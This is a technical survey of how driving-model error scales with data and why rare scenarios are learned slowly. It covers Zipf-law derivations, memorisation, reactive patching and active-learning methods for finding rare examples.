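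Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their budgets do not cover a wide enough range to establish a power law for simulated failures or for the distance between predicted and actual paths. A parabola fitted the distances better than a power law did. The failure count also includes both collisions and cases of driving too slowly, so we cannot tell from it how fast collisions alone declined.

### Lane keeping, lane changes and turns

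Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, studied models that go straight from camera images to a planned path. Their datasets, from NVIDIA, ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours, doubling each time. They mainly measured the distance between the car's predicted and true positions three seconds later. They also fitted the curve using only the datasets up to 2,048 hours and checked how well it predicted the error on the larger datasets.

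| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error at 4,096 hours | Error at 8,192 hours | Forecast of hours needed for the 8,192-hour error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m | 4,931 |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m | 2,789 |
| Lane changing | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m | 10,000 |
| All driving | 100% | 0.936 m | 0.912 m | 4,793 |

Over the whole range, the fitted curves fall by about 40% for lane keeping and turning but only about 30% for lane changing. Overall error mostly reflects lane keeping, so a problem with lane changes would barely affect it. The forecasts were too optimistic for everything except lane changing. For turns, the model needed almost three times as much data as the curve predicted.

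Naumann and colleagues used all the data to estimate how much more driving would be needed to reduce the error further. A 1% cut would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% cut 29,000, and a 5% cut 273,000. Their α for overall error was about 0.4, which implies that less than six times the data would halve the reducible part. Small cuts in the total error still need this much driving because little reducible error is left. The fitted floor is about 93% of the error at 8,192 hours, so on this curve no amount of data would cut the error by 7%.

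However, a larger network needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller network's error at 8,192 hours. For lane changes the saving was greater, at 78% less data. At least some of the slowing had therefore come from the small network.

The simulator results were less encouraging. On two quiet highway routes, the distance the car drove before leaving the road grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about a kilometre. Neither a larger planning component nor altered training images helped. Naumann and colleagues partly blame the training method, since a model that only copies good driving never learns to recover from its own small errors. Their result differs from Waymo's, but Waymo's models received positions already extracted from the sensors, while theirs had to interpret simulated camera images that look different from real ones.

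### Average error is not the rate of rare failures

Suppose a model makes mistakes in 5% of ordinary driving, which is 99.9% of the total, and fails in half of the rare scenes that make up the rest. Its average error is 5.05%. If more data halves the ordinary mistakes but does not reduce the rare failures, the average falls to 2.55%, so the learning curve improves sharply even though the car is no safer in the rare scenes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that with scaling laws in general, a smoothly improving average can hide catastrophic failures in rare cases.

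A model whose planned paths are closer on average to a human driver's can still add dangers more often. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three driving models on 151 difficult scenes. Reviewers judged whether each planned path added a danger that the human driver's path did not have. The model with the lowest average distance from the human path, 2.44 metres, added a danger in 65% of scenes, while the model with the highest, 2.62 metres, did so in 51%. The distances differ only slightly, and an added danger is not a collision. But a small deviation towards another car matters more than a large one into an empty lane, and average distance doesn't account for what the car deviates towards.

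More data may also improve a model without fixing its rare errors. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on increasing numbers of recorded scenes, then tested whether the models' internal activity contained predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. With more data, the models became better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles but still did not identify the dangerous ones early enough in near-collisions.

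A model's average loss can depend little on the variety of its training data. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate driving video. When they cut the distinct footage from 5,500 hours to 55 and repeated it to keep the amount of training the same, the loss of a mid-sized model rose by only about 4%, even though 55 hours can contain very few of the situations in the long tail.

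### When the whole curve moves

A learning curve describes one model design trained in one way. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs usually lowered the curve without changing its slope. In one of their language experiments, a different training algorithm lowered the loss by about 5%. With an α near 0.095, getting the same 5% from data would have taken about 70% more data, and a flatter curve would have required even more.

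In driving, changing what a model is trained to predict can reduce error much more than adding data. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 70 million video frames. Increasing the training set from 700,000 frames to 70 million reduced one model's average distance from the human driver's path by only 4%. Training it on the same 70 million frames to predict future images as well as the car's actions reduced the distance by a further 29%. This change made the model slightly worse at 700,000 frames, so a small trial would have led the team to reject it. In a second model, it cut collisions by 16% at 70 million frames, although the test had only 100 scenes.

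Jeon and colleagues found a similar effect from changing how a model learns. The performance of a model trained to copy recorded drivers began to level off after about 20,000 scenes. A model trained by reinforcement learning in simulation reached much lower collision rates with at most 10,000 scenes, so the plateau depended on the training method.

The largest recent shifts are in general-purpose AI. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, they reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. The error rate fell from 92% to about 26%, which would take more than 300,000 times the data on a single curve with an α of 0.1 and no floor. Developers changed the models, the training and the tools in those 22 months, and patching individual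 failures does not explain the gain.

Extrapolation still works when little else changes. Besnier and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 1.1 billion parameters and predicted the loss of a 9-billion-parameter model to within 3.6%. That error is large compared with the improvement of about 10% that they expected over the 1.1-billion-parameter model.

An extrapolated learning curve estimates only what more of the same data would do for the same model trained in the same way. Naumann and colleagues' estimate of 273,000 hours of data for a 5% gain is an example. It doesn't predict how good a company's system will be once the company has collected that much data, because it will probably have replaced the model by then. Falling error across a company's releases isn't a learning curve either, because the model changes too. If each release has both more data and a better model, error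 can keep falling steadily even while the return on data alone shrinks.

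## Why rare cases are learned slowly

Most of the measured learning curves look like power laws, often with small exponents. One explanation, which doesn't depend on how neural networks work, is that some situations are far rarer than others, and a model can't learn from examples that its training data don't contain.

### Scenarios that follow Zipf's law

In a typical book, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. This is a case of Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the i-th most common item is

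p_i = i^(−s) / Z

Here s is the Zipf exponent, which is close to 1 for words, and Z is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) found that more than half of the different words in the first 20,469 words of one book appeared only once.

The same law can model driving, with scenarios in place of words. Following a car on a clear road would rank near the top, and a motorcyclist lying in the road would rank far down. If s is 2, the 1,000 most common scenarios make up 99.9% of driving. If s is 1.25, they make up only about 85%, and the other 15% consists of scenarios that each occur less than once in 26,000 situations. None of the work discussed here measured s for driving, so these values are only illustrations.

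### Waiting for the first example

Suppose a model handles a scenario correctly once its training data include one example of it, and always fails before then. Its error rate is then the share of situations that belong to scenarios missing from the data. The four steps below derive that share after n random examples, ignoring constant factors.

1. A scenario with frequency p appears about np times among n examples. Scenarios much more common than 1/n have almost certainly appeared, and scenarios much rarer than 1/n almost certainly have not.
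2. Frequency falls as i^(−s), so the scenario with frequency 1/n has a rank of about k = n^(1/s).
3. All the scenarios beyond rank k together make up a share of about k^(−(s−1)).
4. Putting n^(1/s) in place of k gives a missing share of about n^(−(s−1)/s).

So the learning-curve exponent α is (s−1)/s, which is 0.5 for s = 2 and 0.2 for s = 1.25.

Hutter derived this result for a program that stores labelled examples and looks them up. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the same exponents in simulations with 1,000 categories and values of s from 1.3 to 2.1. They also proved that the exponent stays the same if the model needs several examples of each scenario instead of one. If it needs 100, the team must collect about 100 times as much data to reach a given error, but halving the error still requires multiplying the data by the same factor.

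The formula assumes an endless list of scenarios. Hutter and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) both point out that with a finite list, the power law eventually gives way to an exponential decline, once only the rarest scenarios remain. This faster decline may come too late to help a company, which would first have to collect enough data to contain nearly every scenario on the list.

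The formula also counts every failure equally. Zhao and Ren instead let a scenario's importance fall with its rank i at a different rate from its frequency. If importance falls as i^(−w), the exponent α becomes (w−1)/s. Suppose s is 2, but failures in rare scenarios do more harm, so w is only 1.5. Then α is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and halving the expected harm takes 16 times the data instead of four times.

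A company can also change the mix of its training data. *A Tale of Tails* (2024), a study of training on AI-generated data, covers scenarios whose Zipf exponent is s in use and s′ in training. Error then falls with an exponent of α = (s−1)/s′. If s is 2 and the company oversamples rare scenarios until s′ is 1.25, α rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This is the theoretical case for targeted data, although a company can only oversample scenarios that it knows how to find. The paper also considers data with the tail cut off beyond some rank. If only a tenth of the examples come from the full range of scenarios, learning the scenarios beyond the cut takes ten times as many examples in total. If none do, those scenarios never appear and the error plateaus.

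### Learning from a single example

The coverage argument assumes that one example is enough, but a real model that learns from one example usually does so by memorising it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines a model as having memorised an example's label if it gives the right label when the example is in the training set, but probably would not if engineers removed the example and retrained the model.

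Feldman argues that when data has a long tail of rare cases, limiting memorisation reduces accuracy, although engineers often do it so that a model learns general patterns. Suppose a dataset of n examples contains exactly one picture of a certain kind. If that kind has a frequency of about 1/n, the model will meet it again and should learn it, but if it is so rare that it will hardly ever return, learning it is pointless. A single example can't show which is true, so the best policy is to learn all such examples. The same uncertainty applies to a failure report from the road, since engineers can't tell from one report whether the situation occurs once in a million miles or once in a billion.

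Feldman proved that each time a model fails to fit an example that is the only one of its kind in the training data, its error rises by the average frequency of such kinds. Feldman illustrated this with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 possible kinds, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. If there are ten equally common labels, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and one that does no better than guessing on those examples has an error rate of about 22%.

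The penalty nearly disappears if every kind of case is either common or so rare that it won't appear again, with none at frequencies near 1/n. So the penalty comes from the middle of the tail, which a larger dataset would cover properly.

In later experiments on image datasets, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples significantly lowered accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also mentions support from language tasks, but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples may also help a model with new combinations of rare features. If so, the coverage formula is too pessimistic, because a model could handle some scenarios before its data contained any examples of them.

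### Noise from ordinary examples

Training can also be slower than the coverage formula implies. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that ordinary examples interfere with learning from rare ones. Many road situations have several acceptable responses, such as merging left or right, but a recording contains only the one the driver chose. Even if a model already gives each option the correct probability, every new example pushes it toward the option that driver took.

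The argument concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a training method that adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each example or small batch. Suppose a rare scenario occurs with frequency p and has one correct response.

1. In T training steps, the scenario appears about pT times. Each time, it pushes the relevant parameters in the same direction, so the total push, the signal, is proportional to pT.
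2. Ambiguous common examples appear in most steps and push in random directions. These pushes partly cancel, as in a random walk, so their total grows only as √T.
3. If the input has d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each random push falls in the direction that matters for the rare scenario. The noise is therefore about √(T/d).
4. The ratio of signal to noise is p√(Td). The model learns the scenario reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which takes about 1/(d·p²) steps.

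For example, if d is 1,000 and the scenario occurs once in a million examples, the model needs about a billion steps. The scenario first appears after about a million steps and has appeared about 1,000 times by the end. The formula also implies that noise matters only for scenarios rarer than 1 in d, because a more common scenario takes longer to appear for the first time than to overcome the noise.

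The number of appearances needed, 1/(d·p), grows as scenarios get rarer, so noise changes the learning-curve exponent, whereas the fixed number of examples in Zou and colleagues' proof did not. After n steps, the model has learned scenarios with frequencies above about 1/√(dn), instead of 1/n. The rest of the coverage argument is the same and gives an error proportional to n^(−(s−1)/(2s)), with half the coverage exponent.

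| Zipf exponent | α from coverage alone | Data to halve the error | α with noise | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 0.25 | 16 times |
| s = 1.25 | 0.2 | 32 times | 0.1 | about 1,000 times |

At an α of 0.1, cutting the error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would take 10^20 times as much data.

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The network has only one hidden layer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would learn even more slowly, but they don't prove it.
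- Training uses plain SGD on one example at a time, though they say that small batches behave similarly.
- They constructed the dataset for the purpose. In 90% of examples, the input is of one common type and a coin flip decides between two labels. The other 10% are rare examples that follow Zipf's law, each with one fixed label.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no experiment. They also lead Mobileye, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and their post ends by referring readers to Mobileye's tool, Meteor.

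They say that the result for s = 1.25 is close to the exponents of language models. This is weak support, since they chose that value of s rather than measuring it, and Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.095 came from a formula with no floor on the loss. An exponent alone also can't identify the mechanism. For example, if Naumann and colleagues' α of about 0.4 for driving described the share of failed scenarios, it would imply an s of about 1.7 under coverage alone but an s of 5 with noise.

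A different training method could avoid some of the slowdown in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model, which arises because common and rare scenarios share parameters and SGD updates them together. They also describe the slowdown as an information-theoretic limit, which would mean that the data don't contain enough information to learn faster, but Hutter's results suggest otherwise. He considered a learner that keeps a separate record for each scenario and averages over noisy labels. Noise gives this learner an error floor and some additional error that shrinks quickly, but the part of the error due to the long tail falls at the same rate as before.

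Other work also shows how much the training method matters. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analysed a simple next-word predictor trained without random noise. For s above 1, the error fell with the number of steps at the coverage rate, (s−1)/s. Zou and colleagues did find roughly half the coverage exponent, with a measured divisor of 2.03, but for another reason. In their model, a rare pattern gets fewer corrections and each correction is also weaker.

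Developers often train language models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that SGD is slow when rare classes make up much of the data, and that it improves when engineers give those classes more weight. Adam consistently did better than SGD on such data. Kunstner and Bach estimated that a simplified version of Adam needs about 100 times fewer steps than plain gradient descent for typical vocabularies with s = 1, but it did worse with lighter tails. The Mobileye formula may therefore not apply to a driving model trained with a different optimiser.

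### Fixing failures one at a time

A company that repairs failures as they occur has to wait for each one to happen. Chang and colleagues, at NVIDIA, modelled this wait in their paper on reactive patching. In their model, a system starts with M scenarios that it can't handle, and each round one of them comes up, all with equal probability. If engineers haven't fixed that scenario yet, they try to, and succeed with probability q.

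When r failures remain, the chance that one of them comes up and the fix works is q·r/M, so the next successful fix takes M/(q·r) rounds on average. Adding up these waits from r = M down to r = 1 gives the expected total:

(M/q) · H_M, where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/M

This is the coupon collector's problem, named after a collector who keeps drawing duplicates while looking for the last few coupons. With 1,000 failures and fixes that work half the time, eliminating all of them takes about 15,000 rounds. Half of the failures are gone after about 1,400 rounds, while the last one alone takes about 2,000.

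In Chang and colleagues' model every scenario is equally rare, although they describe the later rounds as dominated by the discovery of rare scenarios. Each remaining failure has the same chance of disappearing in every round, so the number of failures declines exponentially, as in Koopman's example of equally rare surprises. It halves about every 1,400 rounds, so getting from 1,000 failures to one takes about ten halvings, or 14,000 rounds. The last failure takes a long time to find, but by then it accounts for only a thousandth of the original failure rate.

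Power-law slowing therefore requires failures to have unequal frequencies. Each failure still declines exponentially, but the common ones go quickly and the rare ones slowly. Hutter shows that the sum of many such declines is close to a power law if the frequencies follow Zipf's law. The table shows the share of the original failure rate that remains in each of the two cases, for 1,000 initial failures and fixes that work half the time.

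| Rounds | Equal frequencies | Zipf frequencies, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 15,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| 60,000 | almost 0% | 0.3% |

When scenario frequencies follow Zipf's law, repairs work much better at first, because the first failures to appear are those that contribute most to the failure rate. Later, quadrupling the number of rounds only about halves the failure rate. The rarest of the 1,000 scenarios would come up about once in 1.6 million rounds.

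The model also predicts a backlog of failures that engineers have seen but not fixed, because they move on to the next failure after an unsuccessful attempt. With 1,000 equally likely failures and fixes that work half the time, the backlog peaks at about 250 after 1,400 rounds. Chang and colleagues point out that someone has to track each of these failures and retest it when the machine learning model changes.

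### Fixing groups of related failures

Chang and colleagues propose fixing related failures together. Suppose the M failures fall into K equal groups, and one successful fix removes a whole group. If such a fix works with probability g, the expected total is (K/g) · H_K rounds. With 1,000 failures in 100 groups of ten, and group fixes that work 10% of the time, the total is about 5,200 rounds. Fixing the failures one at a time took 15,000 rounds, even though each individual fix was five times as likely to work.

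The advantage depends on group size. If individual fixes work 50% of the time, fixing groups of ten is faster when the group fix works more than about 3.5% of the time. For pairs, the threshold is about 23%. If every failure has its own cause, K equals M and grouping has no advantage. Chang and colleagues say that even then the backlog is no worse than under individual repairs, but their formulas support this only if both kinds of fix are equally likely to work. Elsewhere they assume that group fixes are harder, which would make the backlog larger.

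Grouping speeds up the decline but leaves it exponential, because every group still has the same frequency in the model. Grouping could help more in a real long tail. If a rare failure shares its cause with a common one, fixing the common failure also removes the rare one, with no need to wait for it to occur.

Chang and colleagues would find the groups by starting from written requirements, such as government guidance and a state driver's handbook, instead of from the failures. They would then match a crash into a parked firetruck to broader requirements, such as yielding to public service vehicles and recognising people near them. They argue that this would have prevented the later failure in the staged school-bus test. They haven't tried the method on a trained model, and they list finding the relevant factors and matching failures to them as open problems.

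In the model, a successful fix of either kind is complete and permanent and never breaks anything else, which is optimistic. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, about 23% of ReCogDrive's planned paths still hit the hidden pedestrian after five rounds. A group fix that removes most but not all of a group's failures would leave the rest for another round.

Chang and colleagues accept that reactive patching is sometimes the better choice. It is quick and cheap, and it suits urgent failures that need an immediate, targeted fix. It may also be enough when the possible errors are few and easy to list, when failures don't share causes, or when fixing failures as a group is far harder than fixing them one by one. It can also suit products with vague or changing goals, such as a meme generator meant to produce viral posts, because user feedback may be the most reliable guide to what needs fixing.

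## Choosing training examples against taking them at random

Engineers need labelled examples of a failure to repair it, and when the failure is rare, labelling at random is very expensive. Suppose a company wants 1,000 examples of something that appears in one recording out of 100,000. If it labels recordings at random, it has to label about 100 million. If a search tool returns one true case in every ten results, the company has to check only 10,000. At ten seconds per recording, labelling at random would take one full-time worker about 140 years, and checking the search results would take about 28 hours.

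The search reduces the labelling needed, but not the driving. The archive must contain 1,000 cases for the search to find that many, so the cars still have to make about 100 million recordings, and more if the search misses some cases.

### Searching outward from a few examples

One way to search is to look for recordings that resemble a few known cases. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, tested a version called SEALS on 611 visual concepts, the rarest appearing in one image out of 50,000. For each concept, they started with five images that showed it and 95 that did not, and trained a simple classifier on the images' embeddings. SEALS then collected the unlabelled images nearest to each labelled one, used the classifier to pick 100 of them for labelling, and retrained the classifier. It repeated these steps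 until it had 2,000 labels.

One test used a pool of about 640,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. Labelling the 2,000 images that the classifier was least sure about gave an average precision of 0.695 out of 1, compared with 0.436 for 2,000 random images and 0.699 for the whole pool. Labelling the images most likely to show the target concept instead found 74% of all the true cases, or roughly one for every two to four labels. A random sample of 2,000 images would contain only two to four true cases in total.

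The method has weaknesses that matter for rare failures. It worked better for "monster truck" than for "meal", because monster trucks look more alike than meals do. On a second collection with rarer and more scattered concepts, it found only 35% of the true cases. At that rate, the company in the first example would need about 290 million recordings to obtain its 1,000 cases. On a pool of 10 billion images, choosing the most likely matches produced a poor classifier, probably because many of them were near-duplicates. The method also needs examples to start from, and there are none for a failure that nobody has noticed.

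### Labelling what the model is unsure about

A model may be unsure in a situation that nobody thought to search for. Uncertainty sampling, the best-known form of active learning, sends such cases for labelling. For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the entropy of the model's answer:

H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to "yes". Entropy is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when the model is certain, so this rule misses every mistake the model makes confidently.

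It also can't distinguish ignorance from ambiguity. A model may give a 50% chance of a pedestrian because it has seen nothing similar, or because the image is too dark for anyone to tell what it shows. One remedy is to train several models and subtract the average entropy of their answers from the entropy of their averaged answer. The difference is zero if every model answers 50% and largest if half answer 0% and half answer 100%, so choosing examples with a large difference favours cases where the models disagree.

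Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, used this rule at NVIDIA. They started with 100,000 random images from a collection of 847,000 and added 200,000 in each of three rounds. In one variant, the rule could also pick images already in the training set, which repeated them without new labelling. The scores are weighted average precision out of 100.

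| Training images, counting repeats | Random | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen, repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| 500,000 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 |
| 700,000 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

When images could not be repeated, the advantage over random selection almost disappeared by the third round. Some of this was inevitable because two sets of 700,000 images from a collection of 847,000 must largely overlap. But the chosen set's score also fell as the set grew, probably because easier images diluted the difficult ones. Allowing repeats prevented this decline and needed only 402,000 distinct images. The full collection scored 69.0, so the balance of the training data mattered more here than its size.

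Counting images also overstates the advantage of choosing them by disagreement, because each object in an image costs money to label. In a comparison of scoring methods, the images chosen by disagreement contained 29% more objects than random ones.

Haussmann and colleagues also had the rule and human experts each choose 19,000 images from 2 million taken at night, to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists. The rule's choices raised the score for bicycles by 5.9% and the experts' choices by 1.4%, but half of the test images came from the rule's selection. On test images that the experts had chosen, the gains were 3.2% for the rule and 2.3% for the experts. The experts tended to pick long runs of similar frames from the same video, but an uncertainty rule can do the same, because neighbouring frames get similar scores.

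Diversity rules are meant to avoid such duplicates. The core-set method repeatedly adds the example that is farthest, in embedding space, from everything chosen so far. When Haussmann and colleagues combined it with uncertainty in batches of 10,000 images, the score rose from 70.4 to as much as 71.3, compared with 69.7 for random selection. On its own, the method is poorly suited to finding a particular rare event because it spreads its choices over the whole pool, and a rare concept occupies very little of it. In tests by Coleman and colleagues, it never beat random sampling. The farthest example may also be an outlier, such as a corrupted image.

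### Rare objects and hard objects

More data should help with unfamiliar objects but not with objects that the sensors barely captured. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) tested this distinction at Waymo in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. They trained a detector on a random, fully labelled tenth of a driving dataset, then used several rules to choose 1,268 of the remaining object tracks, about 3%, for people to label. A track is one object followed through a recording. The detector labelled the rest automatically.

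The paper's own rule used a second network to estimate how common each object's features were, and chose the objects with the least common features. The table gives the average precision for vehicles, out of 100. Vehicles longer than 7 metres represent rare ones.

| Rule for choosing tracks | All vehicles | Vehicles of 3–7 m | Longer vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.3 | 88.1 | 35.5 |
| Detector's worst errors | 86.5 | 87.5 | 34.1 |
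| Largest predicted size | 86.5 | 87.1 | 49.8 |
| Rarest features | 88.2 | 88.8 | 48.3 |

Choosing the worst errors did no better than random selection, even though this rule used the correct labels. It tended to select objects that were simply hard to see. Choosing by predicted size improved results on the longer vehicles it was designed to find, but gave a lower overall score than random selection. Choosing by rareness did almost as well on longer vehicles without targeting them, and it also improved results on the rest.

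A simple filter can separate many of the hard cases from the rare ones. Only 2.6% of randomly chosen tracks were longer vehicles, compared with 13.7% of those chosen because detectors disagreed. When Jiang and colleagues discarded objects that were more than 50 metres away or had few laser readings, the figure rose to 24.6%. But some of the rarest objects in the dataset were labelling mistakes, so people still need to check the objects that a rule selects as rare.

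### What extra examples of two rare manoeuvres bought

Finding rare examples is worthwhile only if training on them reduces the error enough. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured this with about 4 million recordings of human driving, or about 30,000 hours. They first trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million recordings. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell in proportion to n^(−0.188), where n is the number of recordings. At that rate, halving the error takes about 40 times the data. Like Kaplan and colleagues' formula, theirs does not include a minimum error that more data cannot remove, so it may understate α, which is 0.188 here.

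Next, Zheng and colleagues held the training set at 2 million recordings and increased the share of two scenario types that the model handled badly. They describe the increases as doubling and quadrupling, but the actual multiples were 1.5 and 4.4 for one type and 2.3 and 4.0 for the other. The last column gives the learning-curve exponent implied by each step.

| Scenario type | Recordings of this type | Error | Implied α |
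|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 | 0.28 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | 0.27 |
| Side road to main road | 643 | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | 0.22 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | 0.18 |

Zheng and colleagues report that the first increase cut the error by 9.7% and 16.9%, and the second by 32.9% and 22.8%. (The last figure should be 24.6%, according to the errors in their own table.)

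Over the whole range, α was about 0.27 for the first type and 0.20 for the second, only slightly better than 0.188. Targeting required relatively little data because there were so few recordings of each type to begin with. Halving the error on the second type would take about 30 times as many recordings of it, or roughly 20,000, which is 1% of the training set. Halving the average error by adding ordinary driving to the 2 million recordings would take about 80 million. But the gain from targeting slows as recordings are added, as on any other learning curve. If the same power law held, the next halving on the second type would require about 600,000 recordings of that one manoeuvre.

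These exponents are rough because they come from only two scenario types and three training sets. Zheng and colleagues do not report how performance on the other scenarios changed when their share of the training set shrank. They also measured the targeted gains only in open-loop tests. In their closed-loop simulations of the models trained on ordinary data, safety scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings.

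### Fitting a curve for each cluster

If the return on each kind of data shrinks at its own rate, a company can estimate the rates and always add the kind that currently helps most. MOSAIC, a method from NVIDIA, does this. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divided a pool of driving clips into clusters by city, and fitted a curve to the gain in driving score from each:

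gain(n) = a(1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here n is the number of clips added from the cluster, a is the largest gain the cluster can provide, and τ sets how quickly that gain runs out. The next clip adds about (a/τ)·e^(−n/τ). For example, suppose cluster A has a = 4 points and τ = 500, and cluster B has a = 8 points and τ = 4,000. The first clip from A adds 0.008 points, and the first clip from B adds 0.002. After about 700 clips from A, the next clip from either cluster adds about the same amount, and MOSAIC starts drawing from both.

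In the larger experiment, Dimlioglu and colleagues trained Hydra-MDP, the winner of a 2024 driving-planner competition, on 1,000 ten-second clips. They then used each selection method to add clips from a pool of 31,539. Before any clips were added, the model scored 72.0 out of 100 on a combination of nine measures, including collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights.

| Clips added | Random | Uncertainty | Core-set | MOSAIC |
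|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |

MOSAIC needed about 82% fewer clips to match the score that random selection reached with 4,000. Core-set, a much simpler method, needed 75% fewer. MOSAIC's gains shrank from 4.3 points for the first quadrupling of added clips to 2.6 for the second. It took clips mostly from Boston and Singapore at first, then from Pittsburgh until the Pittsburgh clips ran out after about 3,700 selections.

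The fitted curves assume that each cluster has a ceiling, but the experiment doesn't test this. Each curve has two adjustable parameters, and the researchers fitted it to two short pilot runs, so it would usually pass through both points whatever the true shape. The pilot runs used 200 and 400 clips per cluster, while the final selections ran to thousands.

Much of MOSAIC's early advantage came from ranking the clips within each cluster by the current model's driving score on them. A version that ranked clips without clusters did about as well until the budget passed 800 clips. The ranking relies on detailed annotations, such as boxes around vehicles, so a company would have to annotate its pool before choosing from it. MOSAIC therefore mainly saves training time. At the largest budget, it reached random selection's score with 57% less computing, including the pilot runs, and core-set's score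 with 16% less.

### When random selection is hard to beat

Uncertainty sampling did much worse than random selection in Dimlioglu and colleagues' experiment, and after 1,000 added clips its score was below the starting point. Other recent work also finds that selection often brings little or no benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested it on preference data for training language models, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. The method chose pairs the model was uncertain about, then filtered them by the difference in estimated quality between the two answers, and it had trouble improving on random choice. One likely reason is that the current model had written the candidate answers, so the pool was already full of relevant examples.

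Other ways to cope with scarce labels may also help more than active learning. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) compared it with data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of labelled examples, and semi-supervised learning, which trains on unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones. Active learning gave much smaller gains than either. Uncertainty methods still beat random selection when combined with the other two techniques, but diversity methods did not do so consistently.

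Whether chosen examples work better than random ones can depend on how error is measured. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), a study of a car-window seal, found that 76,000 chosen examples gave a better overall fit than any random set of up to 100,000, but an average error 25% higher than 60,000 random examples gave. The fit measure penalises large errors heavily. For a safety system, having fewer large errors might matter more than having a lower average error.

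Some reported gains may also come from poor comparisons. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of work on wildlife data, reports that random sampling results differ by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings. A gain of a few percent over one random run is therefore weak evidence that selection helps. According to the review, selection can match or trail random sampling when the first model has few labels to learn from, when batches are large, or when conditions change. It also reports that researchers almost never include validation labels in the labeling cost.

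These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies selected from different pools. Random selection does well when a pool is already rich in useful examples, and badly when the target is one image in thousands. Dimlioglu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When they repeated their experiment on a pool from which others had already removed trivial driving, MOSAIC's saving over random selection fell from about 80% to between 60% and 70%. Luo and colleagues' modest gain from using failures to choose examples also fits, since they had built their whole pool around hidden pedestrians.

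### Discarding data to beat the power law

Companies with more data than they can afford to train on can also discard the least useful examples, a practice called data pruning. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) argued that pruning could make error fall exponentially with the amount of training data, rather than as a power law. The paper analysed a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups. With n random examples, its error falls as 1/n, because most new examples lie far from the boundary and reveal little about it. Keeping only the examples nearest the boundary makes each one more informative.

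If a team always keeps the same share of its data, such as the hardest 20%, the error falls exponentially for a while and then goes back to falling as 1/n. To sustain the exponential decline, the team has to keep a smaller and smaller share of an ever larger pool. The decline is exponential only in the number of examples kept, and the number collected has to grow much faster.

The ranking must also be almost perfect. In Sorscher and colleagues' model, a preliminary classifier ranks the examples. If its boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of the data eventually brings no benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Beyond that point, the error follows a power law again. This is a serious problem because a team that already knew the boundary precisely would not need more data. When data are scarce, it is better to keep the easiest examples than the hardest.

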